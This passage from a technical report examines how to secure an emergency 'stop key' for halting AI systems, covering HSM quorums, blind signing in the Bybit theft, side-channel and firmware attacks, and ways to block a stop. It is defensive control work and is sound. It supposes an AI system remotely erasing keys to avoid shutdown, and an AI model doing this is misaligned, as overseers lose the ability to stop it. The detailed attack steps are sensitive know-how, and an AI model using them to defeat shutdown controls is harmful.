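The first two people alone know only that s = f(3) − 3. Since f(3) is equally likely to be any of the 17 possible values, they have learned nothing about the secret. Real schemes use the same method with primes hundreds of bits long.

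If the operator splits the stop key itself this way, some computer has to add up the shares. That computer then holds the whole key, and malware on it can keep a copy. A single dishonest shareholder can also block a stop command by submitting a false share. If the first person submits 16 instead of 15, the sum comes to 10, and the verifiers will reject anything signed with that key. Secret sharing is therefore better suited to backups than to signing stop commands.

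### Unlocking the module and leaving it open

HSM makers mostly apply secret sharing to the secret that unlocks the module. Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)* describes how this works on the company's Luna HSMs. The module splits a role's login secret across up to 16 small tokens, called PED keys after the PIN Entry Device that reads them. When enough holders present their tokens, the module rebuilds the secret internally and logs the role in. It immediately rejects any share that is a duplicate or doesn't belong to that secret.

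Entrust's *Operator Card Sets (OCS)* describes a similar scheme for nShield HSMs, with up to 64 smart cards in a set. When operators present enough of the cards, the module loads the keys that the set protects into its memory.

In both products, this quorum is required to log in or load the key, but not for each signature. The protection it gives therefore depends on how long the module stays unlocked, which varies a great deal with the settings.

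| Product and setting | What ends the ability to sign |
|---|---|
| Luna, default | The application logs out |
| Luna with activation | Someone deactivates the role, or the module loses power |
| Luna with auto-activation | The same, except that the login survives reboots and power cuts of up to two hours |
| nShield, standard card set | Someone takes the last card out of the reader |
| nShield, persistent card set | The application disconnects |
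| nShield with a time-out | A chosen number of seconds passes |

Activation is the setting to worry about. Thales' *Activation on Multifactor Quorum-Authenticated Partitions* gives the reason for it: fetching the tokens at every login is impractical for many applications. With activation on, the module caches the shared secret at the first login, and later logins need only a password of at least eight characters. For the example operator, a week might go like this:

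1. On Monday morning, three of the five holders present their tokens. The module logs in the signing role and caches its secret.
2. The holders put the tokens back in their safes. The host keeps the password so that it can reconnect without them.
3. On Thursday night, an attacker reads the password from the host, opens a session and submits "halt everything". The module confirms that the role is active, that the password is right and that the key may sign. It returns a valid signature.

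The module has enforced the 3-of-5 rule exactly as configured, even though one credential was enough to sign. If the module runs for a year without losing power, three people approve once, and the password alone is enough to sign for the rest of that year. Malware that takes over a session the host already has open doesn't even need the password.

An attacker with the same credential could also prevent a stop. According to Thales, the roles that use keys can deactivate themselves or each other, so the attacker could deactivate the signing role just before an emergency. The module would then sign nothing until three holders came back with their tokens.

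If the operator inserts the cards only for drills and emergencies and sets a 60-second time-out, an attacker has very little time to use the key. However, malware on the host can wait for a drill and submit its own message during those 60 seconds, because the cards unlock the key for any message.

### Approval for each signature

Some HSMs can require a quorum every time they use a key. AWS CloudHSM offers separate quorums for administration (including creating and deleting users), for managing a particular key (including wrapping it, sharing it or changing its attributes) and for signing with that key. The operator sets a key's quorum values when generating or importing it. An operator can therefore require a quorum for administration while a single login is still enough to sign a stop command.

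The quorum for using a key also depends on the quorums for creating users and sharing keys. AWS limits a key's quorum to the number of users associated with it (the owner and anyone the owner has shared it with). If creating users and sharing keys need no quorum, an administrator working with the key's owner could probably create a few accounts, share the stop key with them, and approve whatever they liked.

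A quorum's protection also depends on what the approvers sign. In AWS's older command-line tool, which supported quorum approval only for user management, approvers signed a token naming the type of service, a key handle and the officer making the request, but not the specific action. The officer could then use the approval once to create a user, delete one or change a password, so someone who thought they had approved a new account might have approved a deletion.

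AWS's *Generate a signature with the ECDSA mechanism in CloudHSM CLI* describes a signing command that takes the message and the approval file as separate inputs, but it does not specify whether the approval covers the message. If it doesn't, a compromised host could collect approvals for a drill and use them to sign a real halt command. A buyer can check this in a few minutes by getting approval for one message and submitting another.

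According to the Swiss manufacturer Securosys, an approver on its Primus HSMs signs an approval containing the type of operation, the name of the key and the data to be signed. The module checks the approvals against the key's policy before it signs. If the policy also gives approvals an expiry time, the module first issues a signed timestamp over the data, the approver includes it in the approval, and the module later compares it with its own clock.

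This prevents a compromised host or a single corrupt approver from signing an arbitrary message. The remaining weak points are in the policy. Securosys' *Authorization Policy* describes separate rules for using a key, modifying its policy, blocking it and unblocking it. An operation with an empty rule needs no approval. A 3-of-5 rule for signing therefore gives little protection if the rule for modifying the policy is empty, because the host could rewrite the signing rule.

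The blocking rule needs care with a stop key. In one of the company's sample policies, a single fraud-detection program can block a key, and two of five analysts must agree to unblock it. That makes sense for payments, where doing nothing is usually the safe choice. But an emergency stop fails if its key is blocked, so blocking that key should require its own quorum.

Failed approvals create a similar problem. Securosys' *Approvers* warns that if an approval's signature doesn't verify, the HSM rejects everything from that approver for five minutes. An attacker on the host might be able to submit invalid approvals in the names of three approvers every five minutes, leaving only two who can approve a stop.

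### Quorums that exist only in software

Many organisations build the quorum into their own software. A web application collects the approvals, records them in a database, and then calls the HSM with its own login. The HSM receives an ordinary signing request from an authorised user and cannot check whether anyone approved it.

Gutmann (2025) observed in *Keeping Malware from Using Security Hardware* that many HSM controls sit in software wrapped around the module's interface, so to get past them "you just go one level lower in the API". A security researcher he knew had extracted keys from an expensive HSM several times by moving from the Java library to PKCS#11, then to the manufacturer's native commands, and finally to the raw data on the wire. This is a second-hand anecdote about an unnamed product, but the reasoning is sound. A rule constrains an attacker only if it is enforced at or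 below the lowest level the attacker can reach, and an attacker who controls the host can reach everything outside the module.

An operator can check whether the module itself enforces the quorum by sending it a signing request through its lowest-level interface with no approvals attached. If the module returns a signature, only the wrapper software enforces the quorum.

Aumasson recommends moving the quorum check into the HSM, as custom code. In his design, administrators sign the rules that define each quorum, users sign their requests with hardware tokens, and the module stores only the administrators' public keys. Someone who controls the host then can't forge an approval or change the rules. But a bug in the custom code could leak secrets or let an attacker run programs inside the module.

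The module also has to store which version of the rules is current. Otherwise an attacker could resubmit last year's rules, which are correctly signed but still list an approver who has since been fired. All three of the example operator's HSMs would need the same record of which rules are current, and Aumasson reports that storage inside these devices is small and slow. Reused approvals are less of a concern if each one contains the full stop command. Replaying the approvals for command number 318 yields only another signature on number 318, which the verifiers no longer accept once it has been used. But if people approve a stop and then call it off, the approvals remain valid unless they expire.

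### How likely three approvers are to answer, or to be corrupt

Suppose the module does enforce 3-of-5 for every signature. If each approver is reachable with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of reaching at least k out of n is

P = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. With p = 0.9, the chance of reaching at least three of the five is 0.0729 + 0.3281 + 0.5905, or about 99.1%. The same formula gives the chance that an attacker controls enough approvers to order a false stop. If each is compromised with probability 0.02, that is about 0.008%, or 1 in 12,900.

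| Approvals needed, out of five | Enough approvers reachable | Enough approvers compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 0.00008% |
| 5 | 59.0% | 0.0000003% |

Three looks like a good compromise for five people. Adding people may be better still. Thales recommends making n large enough to allow for holidays, illness and travel, and with 3-of-7 the chance of not reaching three people falls from 0.86% to 0.02%. The chance of three compromised approvers rises to 0.026%, which is still small. (A bigger quorum also takes longer to assemble.)

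These figures depend heavily on the approvers being independent, which is not a safe assumption here. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared compromise, such as a malicious update to the approval app that all five people use, the chance of a false stop rises to about 1 in 930, nearly 14 times higher than before. Raising the quorum from three to four would cut the risk a hundredfold if the approvers were independent. With the shared app, the risk only falls to about 1 in 1,000, because the malicious update controls all five approvers.

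Shared weaknesses like this are easy to create by accident. Securosys has a mode, designed for European electronic-signature rules, in which an approver can use a new key if a trusted certificate authority has certified it under the right name. This helps when an approver loses a phone, but it also lets whoever controls the certificate authority impersonate every approver. Securosys's optional system for managing approvers' keys centrally keeps encrypted backups of them, so the company recommends putting the backup key under its own quorum.

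Reachability has the same problem, and the timing makes it worse. Approvers may be reachable 90% of the time, but the operator needs them during an emergency, when the company's phones and chat may be down, possibly because the AI system that needs stopping has interfered with them. If reachability falls to 0.7 at such times, the chance of reaching at least three of the five approvers is 83.7%. It would make sense to give approvers at least one means of contact and one way to submit approvals that don't run on the company's network.

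### Blind approval: the Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the loss at 401,347 units of the currency ether, along with other assets, and calls it the largest cryptocurrency theft recorded up to then. At least three signers had to approve each transaction from the wallet, and three approved the one used in the theft.

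The signers used Safe{Wallet}, a service for wallets that need several signatures, and each signed with a Ledger, a small device that keeps a private key and has its own screen. BlockSec's *#2 Bybit Incident* (2026) traces the attack to one Safe{Wallet} developer, whose machine the attacker took over through social engineering. The attacker then put malicious code aimed at Bybit's transactions into the service's web page. The page showed the signers a legitimate transaction but sent their Ledgers a different one, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attacker's version. CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes how, once the attacker had three valid signatures, the new program let them empty the wallet.

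The quorum failed because three people with three separate devices all relied on the same web page to understand what they were signing. The attacker didn't have to steal a private key or break a signature, and needed only one event with a probability of 0.02, instead of three.

The screens on the Ledgers could in principle have exposed the switch, but only if people could read what they showed. Gutmann was replying to Kent Borg, another member of his mailing list, who had pointed out that hardware wallets don't understand this kind of multiple approval. They show a series of program calls with parameters, which to Borg "sounds like lots of hex", the base-16 notation programmers use for raw data. Approving data that one cannot read is known as blind signing, and it confirms only that someone requested approval.

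A stop key could fail in the same way. A compromised host could show all five approvers "drill, test cluster" and submit a halt of all 10,000 systems. In a real emergency, it could show them "halt cluster 7" and submit a harmless command for a test machine, and the approvers would believe they had stopped the system. Per-operation approval inside the HSM doesn't prevent either case, because the module correctly confirms that three people signed the exact bytes of the submitted command.

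### A display the approvers can trust

Each approver needs to see the decoded stop command on a display that the host does not control. The device that holds the approver's key should take the exact bytes that the module will sign, decode them, show the result in plain words, and refuse anything it can't decode. After the approver confirms, the device signs an approval containing those same bytes. If the module will sign only a digest, the approver's device must compute that digest from the full message, because a digest sent by the host could belong to any message.

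This is much easier for stop commands than for cryptocurrency. A wallet like Bybit's can call almost any program with any parameters, whereas a stop command needs only a few fields:

- Action: halt
- Target: cluster 7
- Command number: 318
- Valid until: 14:30 UTC

The screen should show the command number so that approvers can spot an attempt to use up the counter. An approver who knows the last command was number 317 can see that 4,294,967,295 is wrong, and the device could also warn about the jump. Everyone must also agree on which machines the target includes. If the host keeps the list of machines in cluster 7, an attacker can edit the list without changing the command. Having each verifier store its own cluster number is safer.

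Phones are a convenient but imperfect display. For most users, Securosys recommends its own mobile app, which keeps the approver's private key in the phone's security chip. Malware on the phone may be unable to copy the key, but it could still change what the screen shows. A dedicated device with a small screen and very little software is harder to subvert. If the five approvers use devices from two or three suppliers, a single malicious update is less likely to reach a quorum of them.

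### Threshold signatures instead of an HSM quorum

With all the mechanisms so far, except a stop key kept only as shares, the complete stop key sits inside a module, and firmware decides when to use it. A threshold signature scheme removes that single point. The toy RSA key from earlier, with n = 33 and private exponent 7, shows the idea. Split the exponent into 3, 9 and 15, whose sum, 27, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 20. (With this n, exponents that differ by a multiple of 20 give the same result.) To sign the number 2, three devices each raise it to their own exponent:

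- 2³ mod 33 = 8
- 2⁹ mod 33 = 17
- 2¹⁵ mod 33 = 32

The product 8 × 17 × 32 leaves a remainder of 29 when divided by 33, the same signature the whole key produces. No device has held the number 7, and the verifier can't distinguish the result from an ordinary signature. This example needs all three devices. Schemes that need any three of five devices combine the same idea with shares like Shamir's, and many can also generate the shares without anyone holding the whole key.

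The case for using threshold signing in place of HSMs is fairly strong. A thief who steals one device, or finds a flaw in its firmware, gets only one share, which is useless alone. Similarly, a single compromised host can misuse at most the share it can reach. An attacker can't use one credential to exploit a session left open, or bypass a software wrapper that enforces the quorum, because three devices must take part to produce a signature.

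Threshold signing doesn't fix what went wrong at Bybit. The exchange's signers already had separate keys on separate devices, and they would have contributed their shares to the thief's transaction just as readily. Shares kept on five laptops would also each be easier to steal than a key in an HSM. Putting the shares into HSMs solves that, but PKCS#11 has no standard command for threshold signing, so the operator would need custom code inside the modules, with the risks that Aumasson describes.

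A key split into shares is also harder to recover. If three of the five shares are lost, the stop key is gone, but when approvers of an HSM-held key lose three approval keys, the operator can register new ones, as long as a separate group has authority to change the policy. In many threshold schemes, the finished signature also doesn't reveal which three people took part, so the operator couldn't use it to identify who approved a false stop.

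A simpler design gets most of the same benefit. Five HSMs could each hold an independent key, and the verifiers could require valid signatures from any three. No single module could order a halt, each signature would identify its signer, and the modules would need only ordinary signing commands. Safe{Wallet} works on this principle, with the wallet's program as the verifier. The verifiers would need to store five public keys and check three signatures, which is little extra work for a message sent a few times a year. Each signer would still need a trustworthy display.

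## Tamper response and physical attack

Quorum rules and key attributes constrain people who send commands to the module. A thief can ignore the commands and open the case, so an HSM also needs physical protection. Engineers use three terms for it:

- Tamper evidence means that an attack leaves visible traces, such as a torn seal or scratched resin. It helps only if somebody inspects the module afterwards.
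- Tamper resistance means that the construction makes an attack slow and difficult. Hard resin over the chips is an example.
- Tamper response means that the module detects an attack and acts on it, normally by zeroization.

A tamper-evident seal does not deter a thief who does not plan to return the module, and resin only slows the attack. The stop key's security depends mostly on tamper response when the attacker has a private laboratory and a month to work.

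### Physical requirements of FIPS 140-3

The testing laboratory atsec (2019) summarises the standard's physical requirements roughly as follows.

| Level | Requirements |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components |
| 2 | An opaque covering or enclosure, and tamper evidence |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection from direct probing, and tamper response on covers and doors |
| 4 | Tamper response over the whole enclosure, and protection against fault injection (disturbing the chip so that it makes a useful mistake) |

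AMD's *Physical Security* adds that a level 3 module should respond to tampering by immediately zeroizing every secret it stores unencrypted. Levels 3 and 4 also cover abnormal temperatures and voltages. At level 3, the maker can either build in protection against these conditions or show by testing that they don't compromise the module, but level 4 requires built-in protection.

Lifting the lid of a level 3 module should erase the key, but drilling through the side might not. A level 4 module should detect both.

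The version of the standard matters too, and without it a buyer can learn little about tamper response from "Level 3" on a data sheet. *Germany Is Rolling Out Nation-Scale Key Escrow* (Götte, 2025) examines Germany's electronic patient records, whose encryption keys derive from root secrets in an HSM. The specification requires only level 3 of the older FIPS 140-2, which a module can meet with a hard, opaque coating and no active sensors. Götte considers that much less secure than an ordinary card payment terminal. Level 4 of the older standard was already strict. According to the storage maker DataLocker, a module had to be very likely to detect penetration from any direction.

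### How a module erases its keys

A conductive mesh is a set of fine tracks folded around the circuit board, often under resin. A monitoring circuit continuously measures the tracks' resistance or passes a signal through them. A drill bit that breaks one track or presses two together changes the reading and sets off the alarm.

Other sensors detect attacks that leave the mesh intact. Memory chips hold their contents longer after a power cut when they are very cold, so a thief could freeze the module to gain time to read its memory, but a temperature sensor can trigger erasure first. A voltage sensor detects sudden dips or spikes in the power supply, which can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a password.

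A module must be able to erase its keys quickly, even after it has been stolen and unplugged. A common design keeps one master key in a small memory that loses its contents without power, and a battery supplies that memory when the module is unplugged. The other keys are in ordinary storage, encrypted under the master key. When an alarm goes off, the module wipes the master key, which may be only 32 bytes long, and the other keys become unreadable. The battery also powers the mesh and the sensors. If it runs flat while the module has no other power, the master key is lost, just as it would be in an attack.

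### How zeroization can prevent a stop

For most keys, erasure is the safe outcome. A bank that loses a signing key has an expensive week, but the thief gets nothing. With a stop key, the argument for worrying runs like this:

1. A module that has lost the stop key cannot sign a stop command.
2. When a tamper sensor trips, the module erases the stop key.
3. A sensor reacts to a physical change, whatever the cause. The mesh gives the same alarm for a thief's drill, a saboteur's drill and a crack from a fall.
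4. Setting off a sensor is much easier than getting past it.
5. Therefore more people, and more accidents, can destroy the module's ability to sign than can steal the key.

The conclusion seems right, but it matters less for sabotage than it first appears, because an attacker who can reach the module with a drill could also smash it or pull out its cables. Tamper response adds little to that attacker's power, except that its effects, unlike those of pulling out the cables, can't be undone by plugging them back in.

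Accidents and remote attacks are a bigger concern than physical attacks. Administrators can usually order zeroization by command, and on some models repeated failed logins to the top administrator account have the same effect. An attacker on the network, including an AI system acting to avoid shutdown, could use either method without touching the hardware. The operator should therefore keep the administrator's interface off any network the host can reach.

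A cooling failure, a power surge or a rough delivery could also set off a tamper sensor. It is hard to say how often this happens, because an operator that loses one module's keys to a flat battery and restores them from backup has little reason to report it. Whether a triggered sensor erases the keys is partly a design choice. For abnormal temperature or voltage, the standard allows a module to shut down instead. Shutting down is better for a stop key, because the module can sign with it again once conditions return to normal.

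The usual reply to the whole argument is that other copies survive. The example operator has three HSMs at different sites, so losing one key still leaves two modules that can sign. The reply holds under a few conditions:

- The modules don't share a cause of failure. Three modules from the same delivery have batteries of the same age, and a single administrator account with authority over all three could erase all three.
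- Somebody notices each loss before the next one.
- Enough keys remain. If the verifiers accept one signature from any site, one surviving module is enough. If they require signatures from three of five independent modules, the third erasure prevents every stop.
- The operator can replace what it lost. If each site has its own key and the public keys are part of the chips' wiring, an erased key is gone for good.

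Detecting lost keys early greatly reduces the chance of losing all of them. Suppose each of three modules accidentally erases its key once in ten years on average, independently of the others. If the operator makes each module sign a test message every month, the chance that all three have lost their keys just before a test is about 1 in 1.7 million. If nobody tests them for five years, each has a 39% chance of having lost its key, and the chance that all three have is about 6%.

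### EUCLEAK: reading a key from outside the chip

A side-channel attack works out a key from physical by-products of the module's calculations, such as the time they take, the power they use or the radio signals they give off. The attacker only takes measurements, so a mesh or voltage sensor may have nothing to detect.

Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, found such a leak in signature code from Infineon, one of the largest makers of security chips. The code was for ECDSA, a common signature algorithm that uses a fresh secret number k for every signature. The signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The chip derives r from k, and then computes

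s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod N,

where h is the digest of the message, d is the private key and N is a public constant. Here k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo N. Anyone who learns k for just one signature can rearrange the formula to get the private key:

d = r⁻¹(ks − h) mod N.

In a toy example with N = 23, d = 7, h = 3, k = 5 and r = 4, the chip computes s = 20. An attacker who knows k computes 5 × 20 − 3 = 97, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 23. The inverse of 4 is 6, because 4 × 6 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. Multiplying 5 by 6 gives 30, which leaves a remainder of 7, the private key d.

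Infineon's chips took slightly different amounts of time to compute k⁻¹ for different values of k. A small probe near the chip could detect those differences in its electromagnetic emissions. The code included a countermeasure meant to hide k, but Roche still recovered the keys.

The equipment cost about €10,000, including the computer. Roche used an oscilloscope costing about €30,000 more for the final measurements, but believes the cheaper one would have been enough. The attacker needs a few minutes with the device and has to open its plastic case. Roche opened a YubiKey, a small USB security key, in a few minutes. It still worked, but it would need a new case before the owner got it back. The calculation afterwards took about 24 hours. An earlier attack by Roche's company, NinjaLab, on Google's Titan security key needed about ten hours of access.

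Finding the flaw was the hard part and took Roche two years. It had existed for 14 years and gone undetected in about 80 high-level security evaluations.

The leak affected every Infineon security chip that used the company's cryptographic library for ECDSA. Products with these chips included the YubiKey 5 series and the iShield Key 1, according to Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024). The most relevant product for stop keys is the YubiHSM 2, the small HSM from which Biehl and Künnemann extracted keys by misusing its commands. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03 Infineon ECDSA Private Key Recovery* (2024) lists every YubiHSM 2 with firmware before version 2.4.0 as affected. The attacker also needs a login that can sign with the target key.

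Someone with the module and the required login can already sign "halt everything", but the attack also gives them a permanent copy of the key. A technician could borrow the module for an afternoon, put it back, and issue false stops a year later from another country.

Infineon had a working patch by July 2024, but as far as NinjaLab knew when it summarised the work, the patched library had not yet passed a new evaluation. Yubico switched to its own library, but its devices don't accept firmware updates and it offered no replacement programme, so owners of older devices could only buy new ones or switch to RSA or Ed25519. Ed25519 is now a doubtful alternative, because the US National Security Agency's advisory of December 2026 singles out its family of algorithms, as Petersson points out in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (2026).

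The approvers' tokens need the same attention. If the five approvers sign with older YubiKeys, an attacker who knows the PINs and has three of the tokens for a few minutes each can copy their keys and satisfy the quorum indefinitely.

Roche's small probe has to be close to the chip, so a mesh that keeps the attacker outside a sealed box should make this kind of measurement much harder. The mesh does not stop an attacker from measuring differences in response time over the network.

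### Devices offered in place of an HSM

HSMs are expensive, and most servers already contain another component that protects keys. The two differ mainly in how much a person can reach by opening the computer.

| Device | What an intruder can reach inside the computer |
|---|---|
| HSM with a full tamper envelope | Nothing sensitive, without setting off the sensors |
| Separate TPM chip | The wires between the chip and the processor |
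| TPM built into the processor | The flash chip that stores its saved state |
| Processor enclave | The main memory and the wires to it |

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) holds keys for one computer, such as the key that unlocks an encrypted disk. It releases or uses them only if the user enters the right PIN or the computer has started the right software. The older kind of TPM is a separate chip, while the newer kind, a firmware TPM, runs inside the processor.

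The PIN can be short because the TPM limits guessing. By default, Windows sets the TPM to lock after 32 wrong attempts and then allow one more every ten minutes. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) shows how to remove that limit on many PCs with firmware TPMs. These TPMs have no permanent storage of their own, so they keep an encrypted count of wrong guesses on a flash chip on the mainboard. Encryption prevents an attacker from editing the count, but the attacker can still save an old copy and restore it later, which is called a rollback attack.

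Newer PCs try to prevent rollbacks with a counter in the flash chip that can only go up. Werling and colleagues found that AMD's firmware never checked whether the counter had actually increased. When the researchers disturbed the power supply of Winbond flash chips, the chips leaked the secret key that authenticates the counter. Level 4 of FIPS 140-3 specifically addresses this kind of attack, known as fault injection. Two AMD desktops without these counters had no working rollback protection.

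| PIN | Longest search with the limit | Longest search without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four digits (Windows Hello login) | 69 days | 40 hours |
| Six digits (BitLocker disk encryption) | 19 years | 20 days |

Trying 10,000 PINs takes 69 days at one guess every ten minutes. At the 4.14 guesses a minute that the researchers achieved on an AMD laptop, it takes 40 hours.

The attacker has to open the PC and connect a custom circuit board in place of the flash chip's normal wiring. The Hacker News' *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (2026) reported that AMD planned fixes for most of its affected chips by February 2027. Microsoft now recommends PINs of at least six digits.

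If an operator kept the stop key in such a TPM behind a four-digit PIN, a thief who took the computer on Friday evening could be signing stop commands by Monday. Trying every ten-digit PIN would take about 560 years at the faster rate measured for BitLocker, 34.1 guesses a minute. A separate TPM chip avoids the rollback through the flash chip, but its wires are exposed. Earlier researchers had already read secrets from those wires and attacked the chip by resetting it.

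Rollback could also keep a system that uses leases running when it should have stopped. If a verifier stores the number of the last licence it used in ordinary flash memory, someone with access to the machine could restore an older number and reuse an expired licence. Petrie's nonces, which the chip generates afresh, are one way to avoid this.

### Processor enclaves and the DDRop attack

A processor enclave is a protected area for running programs on an ordinary server. Intel's versions are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the server's owner cannot read it. Cloud companies sell this as confidential computing. An operator could put a small signing program and a stop key in an enclave to get something that behaves much like an HSM without buying one.

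*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack on all three. The attacker needs control of the server's main software and one short visit to fit an interposer, a small board on the wires that connect a memory module to the processor. The parts cost $159. Installation takes minutes, and after that the attack runs entirely from software. The researchers suggest that data-centre staff, someone in the supply chain or a government with legal powers could get that access.

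Like the TPM bypass, DDRop exploits a lack of freshness checks. The processor can check that memory is encrypted, but not that it is current. The interposer silently discards some of the processor's writes, so the old data stays in place and still decrypts correctly.

On Intel TDX, the researchers read another customer's protected memory and switched a protected machine into debug mode, which exposes its contents. Both attacks worked only in TDX's default mode. The researchers also forged attestation, the signed report an enclave uses to prove what software it started with, and this worked in the stricter mode too.

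Forged attestation is particularly serious for a stop key because many designs keep the key outside the enclave and deliver it only after checking the enclave's attestation report. An attacker who forges this report can make their own program look identical to the genuine signing program, and the operator's key server then sends it the stop key.

Attacks of this kind have become cheaper and more powerful. The Hacker News (2025) described TEE.fail, which extracted cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD enclaves with a device costing under $1,000. That device could only observe memory traffic, and it had to slow the memory down. DDRop works at full memory speed and changes what the processor reads, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

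In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD said it planned no mitigation because SEV-SNP is not meant to prevent physical attacks. That is a reasonable limit for a general-purpose processor, but it means an enclave cannot replace an HSM wherever strangers or untrusted staff can reach the server. In an HSM with a full envelope, the mesh encloses the processor, the memory and the wires between them. An attacker would have to cut through the mesh to insert an interposer, and the module should erase the key before the interposer is in place.

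Enclaves can also be compromised without physical access. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD SEV-SNP in which a malicious host redirects some of the security processor's memory traffic during start-up. The start-up checks pass even though critical protections were never put in place, and the host can then read and change protected memory or forge attestation. A tamper envelope would not prevent this attack, because the attacker never touches the hardware.

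## Firmware flaws and what certification covers

A tamper envelope keeps people away from an HSM's electronics, but the host's messages still reach the firmware, which must interpret every one. A bug in that firmware may let an attacker on the host take over the module without disturbing the tamper mesh. Nearly all the guarantees described so far depend on the same firmware, because it enforces the key attributes, counts the approvals and keeps the log.

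The firmware also contains far more code than a stop key needs. The key needs one cryptographic mechanism and a handful of PKCS#11's roughly 70 functions, but one HSM that researchers took apart in 2019 offered 250 mechanisms. Its keys and other objects could carry any of 133 attributes, 72 of which the manufacturer had invented. Turning off the key's other uses doesn't remove the extra code, and the host can still send messages to that code.

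### Taking over a certified HSM from the host

The 2019 study is Bédrune and Campana's *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!* Both worked for Ledger, which made the hardware wallets that Bybit's signers used. They examined a card that plugs into a server. Its components were covered in epoxy, and it had a FIPS 140-2 level 3 certificate. They assumed an attacker who controls the host but has no PIN and no physical access to the card.

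The manufacturer lets a card's administrator load custom programs, so the researchers loaded a command shell and a debugger onto their own test card to examine its firmware. They found a Linux kernel from 2009 and one main process that handled every request with full privileges. The firmware had none of the usual defences that make memory errors harder to exploit, such as placing code at unpredictable addresses.

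They then fuzzed the card by sending it large numbers of slightly corrupted messages and watching for crashes. Their fuzzer changed random bytes in the manufacturer's example requests on the way to the card, and it found 14 separate flaws. One worked like Heartbleed, a 2014 bug in web servers. If the sender claimed that a value was longer than it was, the card filled the gap with whatever came next in its memory, which could include keys and the administrators' PINs.

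The most useful flaw needed no login at all. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The attacker starts computing a digest, which requires no secret and therefore no PIN, and asks the card to save its progress. The card returns the saved state as a block of bytes.
2. The attacker changes the byte that records which digest algorithm is in use, and asks the card to restore the altered state.
3. The firmware doesn't check the change. It treats data from one algorithm as if it belonged to another, and this lets the attacker write chosen bytes to a chosen place in memory.
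4. The attacker overwrites an address that the processor is about to jump to, so that it runs the attacker's code with full privileges.
5. That code alters the PIN check to accept any PIN. The attacker logs in as administrator and loads a program that copies the whole flash memory, along with the key that encrypts it.

The attacker could then decrypt every secret in the card offline. One key encrypted the contents of all the slots, so keeping secrets in separate slots did not protect them. That key was stored in memory designed to erase itself if someone opened or moved the card, but the attack ran as a program on the host, so it did not trigger the erasure.

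A further flaw made the takeover permanent. The card accepted new firmware only with a valid signature, which it checked using the manufacturer's certificate. That certificate carried an attribute that users couldn't set. The update tool used the attribute to find the right certificate, but the card never checked that the certificate had it. An administrator could therefore install their own certificate and sign any firmware with the matching key. Ledger's English summary, *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), describes a backdoor that survived a full firmware update and made newly generated keys predictable.

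For a stop key, most of the guarantees would fail together:

| Guarantee | After the takeover |
|---|---|
| Non-exportable key | The attacker copies it, whatever its attributes |
| Login and quorum | The attacker's code can skip any check that the firmware makes |
| Tamper response | No sensor trips |
| Genuine firmware | The attacker can replace it |
| Unpredictable random numbers | The attacker can choose them |
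| Signature log | The attacker can edit it |

The quorum and log entries are inferences. Bédrune and Campana demonstrated the bypass on PINs, but nothing would protect an approval check running in the same process. With ECDSA, an attacker who could predict the random numbers would learn the secret number k and could then compute the stop key from the signature of a single drill.

Blocking a stop is much easier than stealing the key. Each crash made the card restart, and some could be triggered without a login, so an attacker on the host could resend the same bad message whenever the card came back.

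### The manufacturer's response and what remained

Gemalto confirmed on June 10, 2019, that the card was its SafeNet ProtectServer PSI-E2/PSE2, according to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from the security response team for EU institutions. Bédrune and Campana report that the company fixed everything quickly and let them check the new firmware before release. They didn't test the network version of the product.

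Even after the fix for the firmware signatures, the card would still accept an older, genuine version, so an attacker with administrator access could install one and exploit the old flaw. CERT-EU also thought it plausible that modules with similar backdoors were already in service. An operator would struggle to find one because, as Aumasson notes, HSMs may have no remote attestation.

To defend the card, Bédrune and Campana used the manufacturer's development kit to add a filter inside it that intercepts PKCS#11 functions and rejects anything their application didn't need. This blocked most of the flaws they had found, although the code that unpacks messages still runs before the filter. Such a filter suits a stop key well because the list of permitted requests would be short.

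### Advisories from 2025 and 2026

Independent studies this thorough are rare. HSMs are expensive and sit in locked rooms, so few outsiders get to examine one. Most public information about newer flaws comes from manufacturers' advisories, which tend to be brief.

IBM disclosed the most serious recent flaw in February 2026. It was in the software for IBM's 4769 and 4770 HSMs and allowed someone without a login to run commands with elevated privileges. IBM rated its severity 9.8 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and offered new firmware as the only remedy. Six days later, *Critical Vulnerability in IBM Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA)* (2026), from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, reported no confirmed attacks using the flaw.

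Flaws that only disable the module get lower severity scores, but if the module holds a stop key, they can make a stop fail. In March 2025, IBM disclosed that a logged-in user could disable the 4769 with an unusual sequence of valid requests. Another IBM bulletin from 2025 describes a flaw in the 4769's developer toolkit that let a remote attacker disable the HSM without logging in, by making it reserve too much memory. A flaw IBM disclosed in 2022 was harder to recover from. Specially crafted requests could halt its 4767 and 4769 modules, and recovery needed manual intervention. If an attacker sent such a request to all three of the example operator's HSMs, nobody could sign a stop command until someone restored one of them.

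The March 2025 bulletin also lists timing leaks in RSA and ECDSA operations. They resemble EUCLEAK, except that IBM describes the ECDSA attacker as remote.

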